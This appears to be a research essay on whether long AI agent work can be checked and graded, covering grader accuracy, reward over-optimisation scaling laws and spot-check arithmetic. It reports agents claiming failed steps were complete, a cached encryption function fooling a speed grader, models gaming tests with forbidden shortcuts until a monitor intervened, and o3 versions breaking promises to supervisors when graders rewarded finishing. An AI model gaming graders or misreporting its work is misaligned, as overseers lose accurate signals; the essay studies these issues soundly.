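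ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

so a 50% horizon of two years would go with a 90% horizon of between three and four months. The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a trap, meaning a part that calls for ideas or judgment the agent lacks, and that more testing cannot get it past the trap. Greenblatt agreed that part of the gap comes from tasks like these. Someone who hands an agent a year-long project therefore faces a real risk that it contains a trap, even if the agent reliably does other projects just as long.

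### Checking during the work

Greenblatt attributes the long horizons mainly to agents' ability to test and fix their own work. An agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails, and repeats this until the budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them, so a single mistake rarely ruins the project. Several agents can also write tests separately, which makes it less likely that one agent's misunderstanding ends up in both the program and its tests.

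He ranks tasks by who can check them:

1. The agent can check its own work easily and cheaply.
2. A developer can score the work for training, but the agent cannot easily check it.
3. The work is hard for anyone to check.

Only the developer can check some tasks, such as predicting the result of an old drug trial. The developer already knows the result and can score the prediction at once, but the agent can't test it before handing it in. From working with agents, Greenblatt has the impression that they do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only a developer can check. The further drop to tasks nobody can easily check seems to him much smaller. He gives no measurements for either comparison. If he is right, most of the benefit of easy checking comes from agents correcting their work as they go, and less comes from training.

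The ranking is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove the bottleneck only by scoring long work better in training. Suppose a developer could score month-long market studies accurately against later sales figures. An agent would learn from those scores, but it would still have to write each new study without knowing whether it was right. A model that grades against a rubric could help more, since the agent can also consult it during the work, but that would also give the agent many more chances to find out what the grader misses.

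An agent's checks on its own work are limited by how well it understands the task. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent had to build on its own earlier code. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so running out of time was rarely the cause of failure.

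One agent's software for laying out web pages passed all the public tests but gave one type of element the wrong size. Only two public tests covered that element, compared with 22 hidden ones. An agent that misreads a specification repeats the misreading in its own tests, so its program passes them. Zeng and colleagues found that the runs that succeeded on these steps differed mainly in checking against something independent, such as the original program or an official test suite. Most new work lacks such a reference, which is always available when an agent is copying existing software.

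### Easy to check or easy to split

One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that the same tasks are also easy to split, which may explain the long horizons better than easy checking does. Someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A newcomer could do this within a few days without understanding the whole project. Searching a program for security holes also splits well, because different people can look in different places.

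The commenter therefore proposed a different measure of a task's length: the smallest number of hours T such that an unlimited number of people, each working on the task for only T hours, could finish it. By that measure, agents' horizon on these tasks might be a few days or a week. The commenter would not expect equally impressive results on tasks that are hard to delegate to a large team whose members each know little about the whole.

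Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely and said his own agent set-up mostly works by dividing the task. He answered that week-long horizons on the new measure could still speed up AI research a lot. He also thinks agents may become better than people at working this way, because they are already very good at picking up a project from written notes.

Bun's source code consisted of 1,448 Zig files, and agents could translate most of them in parallel. A month-long investigation in which each finding changes what to do next is harder to divide, even if someone could check its conclusion in an hour. So the large software projects are good evidence that agents can do months of work that is both checkable and divisible, but much weaker evidence about work that is only checkable. Greenblatt himself notes that software is harder to build piece by piece when it runs many processes at once or depends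 on clever algorithms.

### Faster programs

Making a program faster is also cheap to check, because a script can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time them. Zeng and colleagues include 18 tasks of this sort. For each step the reward is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are still correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution and 0 otherwise. Multiplying them means that a fast program with wrong outputs earns nothing.

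This check is easy to fool if its designers are careless. While attacking their own graders, Zeng and colleagues submitted an encryption function that stored its answers and returned them when an input was repeated. It measured as 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed call. The nine models averaged a 15.0% success rate on the optimisation tasks, compared with 5.1% on tasks that add features and 2.9% on tasks that move software through successive versions of a standard.

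Agents can still lack good ideas when their work is easy to check. Greenblatt also asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. He could measure progress easily, but the agents achieved only about what a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

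### Formal proofs

Proofs written in a formal language have the lowest checking ratio. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a version in the formal language Lean. That version has 13 million lines, but nobody has to read most of them. A mathematician who trusts the Lean checker needs only to confirm that the statement it accepted is really Fermat's and that the definitions in it mean what they should. The statement, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, takes one line.

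Some properties of software can also be checked this way. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

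The proved claims are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways of starting the libraries' test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will end normally, without a crash or a memory error. A library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing could satisfy these claims.

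To prove that a software library gives right answers, someone first has to define a right answer exactly. This is easy for some programs, such as a file compressor, which is correct if decompressing its output always gives back the original file. No one can write a comparable definition for a market study, so better proof-writing models would not make market studies any easier to check.

### Code that people can maintain

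Tests show whether code works now, but maintainers also need to be able to read, extend and repair it later. METR's *Research Update* compares these standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original job took. Submissions that failed the tests had these faults about as often, so passing did little to predict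 whether a submission had them. Four passing submissions is a very small sample, though, and METR's reviewers were not the maintainers who decide what goes into the projects.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 changes by people that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the changes by people, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

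The gap between test scores and the maintainers' verdicts may be widening. Test scores improved 9.6 percentage points a year faster, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, though METR's November 2026 results are consistent with the study's.

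Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has noted that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's study because people had already screened the tasks for it. There was only one issue out of 27 for which maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests. For training, tests that are too lenient are worse, because an agent then gets the same reward for code that a maintainer would reject as for code she would accept.

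One way to check maintainability without a maintainer is to have agents keep changing the code and see whether it still works. Zeng and colleagues do roughly this with their chains. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts. On average, 54.7% of its attempts still had no failed steps during the first fifth of a task, and 19.2% during the last fifth.

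If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, the model would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher, so its successes cluster, with some tasks going well throughout and others going wrong early. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad early code may make later work harder, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were simply harder than others. Zeng and colleagues have not yet run the experiment that would distinguish these explanations, in which each step starts from a correct solution to the previous ones. A check of this kind takes hours of agent time, while the usual way of finding out takes months, but it cannot show whether people will understand the code.

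### What a partial review finds

A reviewer who cannot check everything can check a sample. Suppose a deliverable has 200 parts, such as the calculations and claims in a long report, and four of them are seriously flawed. The reviewer picks 20 at random and recognises any flaw in them. The chance that all four flawed parts are among the 180 she does not read is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

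so she has about a 35% chance of seeing any flaw at all. For a 90% chance she would have to read 87 parts, nearly half of the report.

A 35% chance of catching a flawed report is too low for a buyer deciding whether to trust a single report, but it can be enough for training. Suppose half of an agent's attempts have no flaws, the other half have four each, and the reviewer passes any report in which she sees no flaws. She then passes all the sound reports and 65% of the flawed ones. By the same reasoning as for the $20 grader earlier, roughly five times as many attempts would make up for the weaker signal. Since each review covers a tenth of a report, the total reviewing time would be half of what it would take to review the original attempts in full, although the agent would use five times as much computing. The reviewer has to choose which parts to read at random, because an agent that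 could learn which parts get read would have a reason to do only those well.

Spot-checking works only if the reviewer can see each flaw by looking at one part. In a month of work, many flaws are in how the parts fit together, as when a forecast in one chapter assumes a price that another chapter rules out. A deliverable with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs of parts. A reviewer who reads 20 parts and compares them all covers 190 pairs, less than 1%. If four of the 19,900 pairs conflict, she has about a 4% chance of finding a conflict, and training would need some 50 times as many attempts to compensate. Comparing every pair at five minutes each would take about 1,660 hours, or more than ten months of full-time work.

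Software has flaws of this kind too. Carlini had to search for pairs of Linux files that worked when his compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both. He knew such pairs existed because the finished system failed when he started it. Running a program tests all its parts together, without anyone having to list the pairs. A report can't be tested this way, so its contradictions come to light only when a reader notices them or someone acts on the advice.

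Dividing the review among many people does not solve this, and it creates another problem when the subject is specialised. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the evaluation into many small tasks.

### Experimental research

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they use a clear measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well conducted, what its results mean and what to try next, but they can test their judgments by experiment or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can rely only on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith considers much of AI safety research normal science, and he is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it, because they have evaluated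 physics and biology well enough for those fields to make clear progress and reach wide agreement.

That record is less reassuring for training agents than it looks, because it describes whole fields over many years, in which later experiments exposed the mistakes of earlier ones. Training needs a verdict on one paper soon after an agent writes it. A full check means repeating the experiments, which uses as much computing or laboratory time as the original did, so the checking ratio is about 1 even if the reviewer does little work. Repeating only some of the experiments uses less, but then the audit arithmetic applies.

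Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague was trying to do honest research, so they can check the colleague's paper less thoroughly. An agent trained on scores may have learned to produce whatever scores well, so its work needs more thorough checking than a person's.

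In Greenblatt's attempts to automate AI safety research, his agents at first often skipped large parts of an assignment. Better instructions mostly corrected this, but the agents still showed poor judgment, making somewhat bad choices or considering a result good when it was not. He could still get them to do relatively simple projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, partly by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would need to.

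### Conceptual and strategic reports

A report on strategy or a philosophical argument may be as quick to read as a scientific paper, but reading it is a much weaker check on whether it is right. Carlsmith observes that people in philosophy, politics and forecasting the distant future disagree far more widely and for far longer than scientists do. A panel of experts can grade such a report in a day, but another panel may well grade it differently. Even if the two panels agree, no experiment will show whether an assumption they share is wrong.

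Business strategy differs in that it eventually produces a number, the money the company makes or loses. Carlsmith notes that such results are few and that training on them is slow. They are also noisy, because so much depends on competitors and luck. Suppose good strategies succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. With a gap of only 0.2, training would need about 25 times as many attempts as it would with a perfect grader. That many attempts aren't possible, because a company can carry out only one strategy at a time. If an agent writes 64 strategies, the company will learn how one of them turned out, perhaps three years later, and will never know what the other 63 would have earned.

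Carlsmith does not conclude that AI will necessarily be worse at conceptual work than at experimental science. In 2025, models already seemed to him better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and conceptual work does not have to wait for laboratories. But he could judge their philosophy only by reading it and thinking about it.

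## Do graders keep up with the models they train?

Developers build graders from the same language models they train as agents. When a new model writes better programs or reports, its developer can also use it to grade them, so graders should improve whenever agents do. If that holds, the $20 grader in the earlier example will become more accurate with each generation of models, and scores for long tasks will become less scarce without any special effort.

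This reply assumes both that better models grade more accurately and that their grades stay accurate after a generator has trained against them for some time. The two premises need different evidence, because accuracy tests mostly use outputs that nobody has optimised to score well with the grader. A grader can therefore do well on such a test and still fail in training.

### How accurately models grade whole programs

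In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tested agents that grade entire software projects. It used a benchmark of 104 tasks, each requiring a complete project based on a written specification. For each task, the team kept up to four projects by various models. The grading agent turned the specification into a checklist, examined the project and gave it an overall score. The team then compared these scores with the projects' results on the original software's test suite, which the grading agent did not receive.

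One measure of agreement is best-of-N accuracy, the share of tasks for which the grader's favourite among the N projects is also the one that does best on the tests. Picking at random from four projects would give 25%. The other is Kendall's tau, which covers every pair of projects for the same task whose test results differ:

τ = (C − D) / P

Here P is the number of pairs, C is the number the grader ranks in the same order as the tests, and D is the number it ranks in the opposite order. Pairs it scores equally count only in P. A perfect grader has a tau of 1, and one that guesses at random averages 0.

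| Grading model | Best-of-N accuracy | Kendall's tau | Average loss from its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.054 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.087 |

The last column gives the difference in test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best available project and the grader's top pick. If there were no ties, the best grader would order about 79% of pairs correctly and the weakest about 71%.

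Better models do seem to grade more accurately. Qwen 3.7 Plus came out a month after Qwen 3.6 Plus and did better on every measure in the table. But a five-point gap is within the noise. With 104 tasks, a score near 67% has a standard error of four to five points, and Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about ten points either way across repeated runs. The 16-point gap between the best and weakest graders is harder to attribute to chance.

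These figures probably overstate how well the graders do by a little. The team chose the projects for each task so that their test results differed as much as possible. In reinforcement learning, a grader has to compare dozens of attempts by the same model at the same task, and those are likely to be much closer in quality.

The same paper also compared graders with people's judgments instead of tests. Two Qwen models used checklists of about 26 items each to grade web pages that eight models had made for 671 tasks. Their rankings of the eight models were close to people's, with a tau between 0.71 and 0.79. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons of individual pages, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. The graders' mistakes largely cancelled out over hundreds of tasks, as random errors do in training.

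### Better instructions, and how to recognise them

The Qwen Team improved its grader by revising the instructions, without changing the model. The first version it compared told the agent to run tests instead of only reading the code, and reached 57.9% best-of-N accuracy. The second made the agent check that the project worked as a whole. The third addressed cases where the agent strayed from its role as grader by fixing the project's bugs before grading it or making excuses for failed tests. The fourth told the agent to read only the parts of the code it needed, which brought accuracy to 67.4%.

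A fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules, and accuracy fell to 59.6%. Tau barely changed, from 0.473 to 0.471, so the fall may be partly noise. The team attributes it to too many rules overwhelming a model of this strength.

Better instructions therefore added 9.5 points, about twice as much as the step from Qwen 3.6 Plus to Qwen 3.7 Plus. This supports the optimists, because it means graders can improve through ordinary engineering as well as through better models. However, the team could tell the fourth version was better than the fifth only because it had 104 tasks with test suites. Someone writing instructions for a grader of market studies would need an equally good benchmark, which would mean paying experts to grade a large set of studies carefully.

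The test suites used to score the graders were also imperfect, and the team calls them an "approximate ground truth". If a project passed its tests but was impossible to maintain, a grader that correctly marked it down would lose accuracy in this comparison. A tau of 1 would mean that the grader had reproduced the tests' results, including their blind spots. Software with a good test suite doesn't need such a grader. These results matter for long, open-ended work only if a model that can stand in for tests can also judge what tests miss, which the experiment did not measure.

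### What graded data adds to training

The Qwen Team also tested whether its grades were good enough to improve a model. An in-house model wrote 19,050 usable software projects and then graded them. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, to imitate the projects that scored at least 8, the team's mark for acceptable work. This raised the smaller model's own score from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 21.61, and training on all the projects raised it to 24.75.

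Choosing projects by grade beat choosing them at random by 1.91 points. But training on a random half of the data raised the score by more than ten points, and training on all of it worked better than training on the best-graded half. The full set also took longer to train on, so grading helps mainly when computing is limited.

The gain may be modest partly because a lot of flawed work meets the pass mark. In the earlier comparison, projects that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher averaged 0.615 on the tests, and even the 30 it gave a 10 averaged only 0.721. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much worse at ranking projects, but those it scored 8 or higher averaged almost the same, at 0.611. As the team points out, a grader that is good at ranking is not necessarily good at filtering. Filtering a large pool mainly requires few false passes (bad outputs that the grader accepts). RL requires a grader that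 ranks outputs consistently and spreads its scores out, because the model learns nothing if every output gets a low mark.

In this experiment the smaller model learned by imitating projects that another model had written. It never trained against the grader, so it had no opportunity to discover what the grader missed. The result is evidence about how accurate the grades are, but provides almost none about whether they would stay accurate if a model trained against the grader.

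Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, used grades as the reward in RL. They stopped coding agents partway through a task and had a model score the unfinished attempts against a rubric written for that task. The rubric and the final tests ranked only about 60% to 65% of pairs of attempts the same way. Even so, the agent trained on rubric scores solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and test results, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens.

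This is good evidence that a rather inaccurate grader can still train a model well. It also suggests a way to avoid the delay on long tasks, because a developer who can score the first day of a month's work does not have to wait for the rest. But a strong model wrote the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts whose test results Yao and colleagues already knew. In preliminary experiments, training on rubrics that a weaker model wrote without such results did not match training on tests. A month-long market study has no test results to base a rubric on.

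### Why false passes matter more as work gets harder

A grader's false passes do the most damage when good work is rare. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 10% of them are good. A grader that passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones will pass 90 good outputs and 180 bad ones, so only a third of the rewarded outputs are good. In general, if g is the share of outputs that are good, a the pass rate for good outputs and b the pass rate for bad ones, then

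share of rewarded outputs that are good = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Cutting the false pass rate from 20% to 5% leaves 90 good outputs and 45 bad ones, which raises the share of rewarded outputs that are good from 33% to 67%. Passing every good output but still passing 20% of the bad ones would raise that share only to 36%.

The same grader becomes less useful as tasks get harder. Suppose only 1% of outputs are good, which is plausible for tasks at the limit of what an agent can do. Out of 1,000 outputs, a grader with a 20% false-pass rate might then reward nine good ones and 198 bad ones. To keep a third of the rewarded outputs good, it would have to cut its false-pass rate to about 1.8%. So when developers move on to longer tasks, their graders have to improve to remain as useful as before.

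The results of later training rounds depend on which bad outputs pass. Suppose the false passes are random, so that any bad output has a 20% chance of passing each time. If each round scales the frequency of every kind of output by its pass rate, as in the earlier example, the ratio of good to bad outputs grows by a factor of 4.5 per round. The share of good outputs rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%. The errors slow training slightly but do not send it in the wrong direction.

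Now suppose that the 180 false passes are all of one kind, such as reports with invented but convincing sources, which the grader always passes. Good outputs still pass 90% of the time. They again make up a third of outputs after one round, but their share then falls to 31% after two rounds and 16% after ten. A better grader that catches three quarters of these fakes has the 5% false-pass rate from the earlier calculation, but the fakes it misses still pass every time. With this grader, good outputs make up two thirds of outputs after one round and 44% after ten.

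An accuracy test before training cannot distinguish these two graders, because both pass 20% of bad outputs at the start. Yao and colleagues' result fits the benign case, in which errors mostly cancel out. Researchers can usually tell whether a particular grader's errors will cancel out only after training a model against it.

### How over-optimisation works

AI researchers call the second case over-optimisation. A model's score from the grader keeps rising, but past a certain point its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores outputs) in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold model" to compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward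 models on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

They measured how far training had moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between its outputs and those of the original model. KL is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With d = √KL, the true reward R followed one of two formulas, depending on the method. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the grader picks one, it was

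R = d(α − βd)

and for RL it was

R = d(α − β log d)

In both cases, α is roughly how much true reward each unit of distance adds at first, and β is how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. In the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the answer the grader scores highest is no better on average than a random one.

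The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formulas therefore do more than describe one dataset, though the researchers warn that the RL version probably fails for very small distances.

Two of their findings support the optimists. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so a generator could train against them for longer, and improve more, before quality fell. Larger generators did not exploit a given grader any more than smaller ones did. A generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. If both patterns held at every scale, making graders and generators bigger together would steadily favour the grader.

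The second pattern has weaker support because it comes from only two sizes of generator. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to break down once models could deliberately manipulate a grader, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. The gold model was a proxy for people, so their measurements leave out any difference between what people reward and what they want.

### Later work on the formulas

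*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic in KL. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate grader. Smaller models also tended to exaggerate simple features such as length more than larger ones did.

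Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the limit on KL, the most that training can gain is roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log pM))

where σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p reflects how far comparisons made for one request help with another. A developer who keeps K well below log pM gives up possible gains, and one who pushes K far above it risks over-optimising. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best achievable reward, although for the smallest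 graders a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Grading more work in the same way would therefore do little to delay the point at which training against a fixed grader stops helping.

The theory, however, assumes that the grader learns about quality only from the comparisons and has no information about answers outside them. The optimists are counting on the knowledge of good programs and reports that a grader already has when it is built from a strong language model. If better models bring more of this knowledge, the same number of comparisons could support more training with each generation. The experiments used only small graders and do not show how much more.

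### Replacing the grader as the generator improves

Over-optimisation against one grader does not have to end training. A developer can collect fresh judgments of the generator's current outputs, train a new grader on them and carry on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies for this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new grader, then each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k stages gives

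R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so replacing the grader adds βd log k. It reduces only the losses that β measures, which come from outputs unlike those on which the grader trained. It does nothing about ordinary noise in the grades, which lowers α.

The formula also implies that with k graders the best achievable reward is k times as high and is reached k times as far from the start, because each new grader allows the same gain again. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, training a single grader on 20,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 raises the achievable gain by about 4%. If the assumptions held, using the second 10,000 to train a new grader halfway through would double the gain.

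Those assumptions are generous. The new grader has to judge the generator's new outputs as well as the old grader judged the earlier ones, and the researchers expected their formula to fail when the stages became too short. The requirement on the new grader matters most for long tasks. As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to find, so judgments of equal quality may take more expert time at every stage.

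The fresh judgments are also expensive. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. If the same minimum applied to month-long deliverables, and an expert spent eight hours on each of the two outputs in a comparison, a new grader would need 32,000 hours of review, which would cost $4.8 million at $150 an hour. Today's models probably need fewer comparisons, but as with the expert review priced earlier, waiting for the reviews would be a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

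Users' reactions can provide some of this renewal at lower cost. The Qwen Team used a model to label engineers' reactions in 535,737 rounds of conversation with a coding assistant. About 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Training on these labels raised the share of tasks solved on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Because engineers react to what the current model does, new reactions keep the signal up to date as the model changes. But few reactions are clearly positive or negative, and month-long projects would produce far fewer reactions.

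### Gaming in a real training run

The Qwen Team's work on coding tasks shows how much an unmonitored reward can mislead, and how much a changing verifier helps. The team trained a model to make software repairs that passed tests, and counted a pass as gamed if the record of the attempt showed the agent using a forbidden shortcut. Without countermeasures, the trained model passed the tests on an average of 68.8% of tasks across three benchmarks. It gamed the tests on 28.57% of all tasks, or about two in five of its passes, and solved only 40.22% honestly.

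The team then added a monitor that examined everything the agent did in each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious successes. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. Gamed successes fell to 0.56% of tasks, and honest successes rose to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model.

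The true rate of gaming may be higher than 0.56%, because the monitor that shaped the training also produced this figure, and any shortcut it missed would count as an honest solution. However, honest solutions rose so much that undetected shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

Gaming spreads partly because training reinforces behaviours that pass more often. One type of shortcut appeared in 4.32% of attempts during training, but those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. If the shortcut caused the difference, and each round of training made behaviours more or less common in proportion to their pass rates, the shortcut would spread to half of all attempts after about 16 rounds. An evaluation at the start would have shown that the shortcut was rare.

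*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this arithmetic, using an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become during RL from how common it is at the start and how much extra reward it earns. After the developers fitted a single constant to one training run, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The equation also predicted how far misbehaviour would fall when they changed the reward. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which flaws in a grader to fix before training starts, provided someone has already found them.

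Even when a grader judges every output correctly, training can spread unwanted habits if they tend to accompany good work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait that tended to occur with quality still became more common as training went on, and traits that tended to occur with poor quality became rarer.

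### Models that learn what the grader wants

Reward-seeking is a more general habit that may matter more than any single shortcut. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when the user or developer wants something else. A model can game a reward without doing this, for example by repeating a trick that worked before. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

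Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. They then gave both copies a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later finds that it cannot finish the task without it.

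A version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap, which measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the grader, grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The versions also sided with the grader more across 14 coding tests as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied by test. They did not become much more responsive to other authorities.

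These versions never received the safety training that OpenAI gives to models it releases, so the figures are weak evidence of how the released o3 would behave. The direction of the change is more informative because it appeared during ordinary training for capability. Deliberately training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to game its reward widened the same kind of gap from 33 to 86 points. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues add that a second model trained this way, Kimi K2.5, changed far less and had also learned to game its reward less strongly.

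This both supports and weakens the optimists' reply. A model that does whatever the grader rewards will do good work if the grader is accurate, and the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But such a model would also quickly find whatever an inaccurate grader overlooks. Replacing the grader might then teach it what now earns reward without strengthening its motivation to do the task properly. Its behaviour on work that nobody grades would be hard to predict.

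Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because working out what graders like helps a model score well on many kinds of task, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of training, predicts that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the training tasks are more diverse. With enough diversity, reasoning about reward can become dominant by the end of training even if it is rare at the start. Developers who widen the range of training tasks so that skills carry over to new work may therefore also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL, so that researchers can test such arguments.

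## Can a stronger model grade a weaker model's long work?

A grader that only just keeps pace with the agent it trains leaves little room for error, and a much stronger one would leave more room. Such a grader could score month-long tasks if a stronger model exists and the developer can use it, if greater general ability makes it a better grader, and if its judgment stays reliable on work that took weeks.

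If all of that is true, a company whose agents can complete two-day projects could use a rival's model that can complete two-week projects to grade their work. Grading like this can help every developer behind the frontier catch up with the leader, but the leader has no stronger model to grade its best one. It can use its largest model to grade the smaller, cheaper ones it also sells, which makes long work cheaper but does not extend the longest work any model can do.

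### How far ahead the best graders are

The gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed models roughly indicates how much help a trailing developer can get from stronger models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models from different years on a single index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

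The gap may be larger on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with models they keep private. Followers can't benefit from that lead because they can use only the models that owners sell, and owners have little reason to help competitors.

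Suppose time horizons double every four months. A grader with a three-month lead would then have about 1.7 times the agent's horizon, and one with a six-month lead about 2.8 times. If the agent has a 40-hour horizon and its work takes half as long to check as to do, then by the earlier formula, L = H / f, the agent's own model could check 80 hours of work, a grader three months ahead about 135 hours, and one six months ahead about 225. On these assumptions, a follower needs a grader about four months ahead to check a 160-hour month of work, and its own model could check that much four months later anyway.

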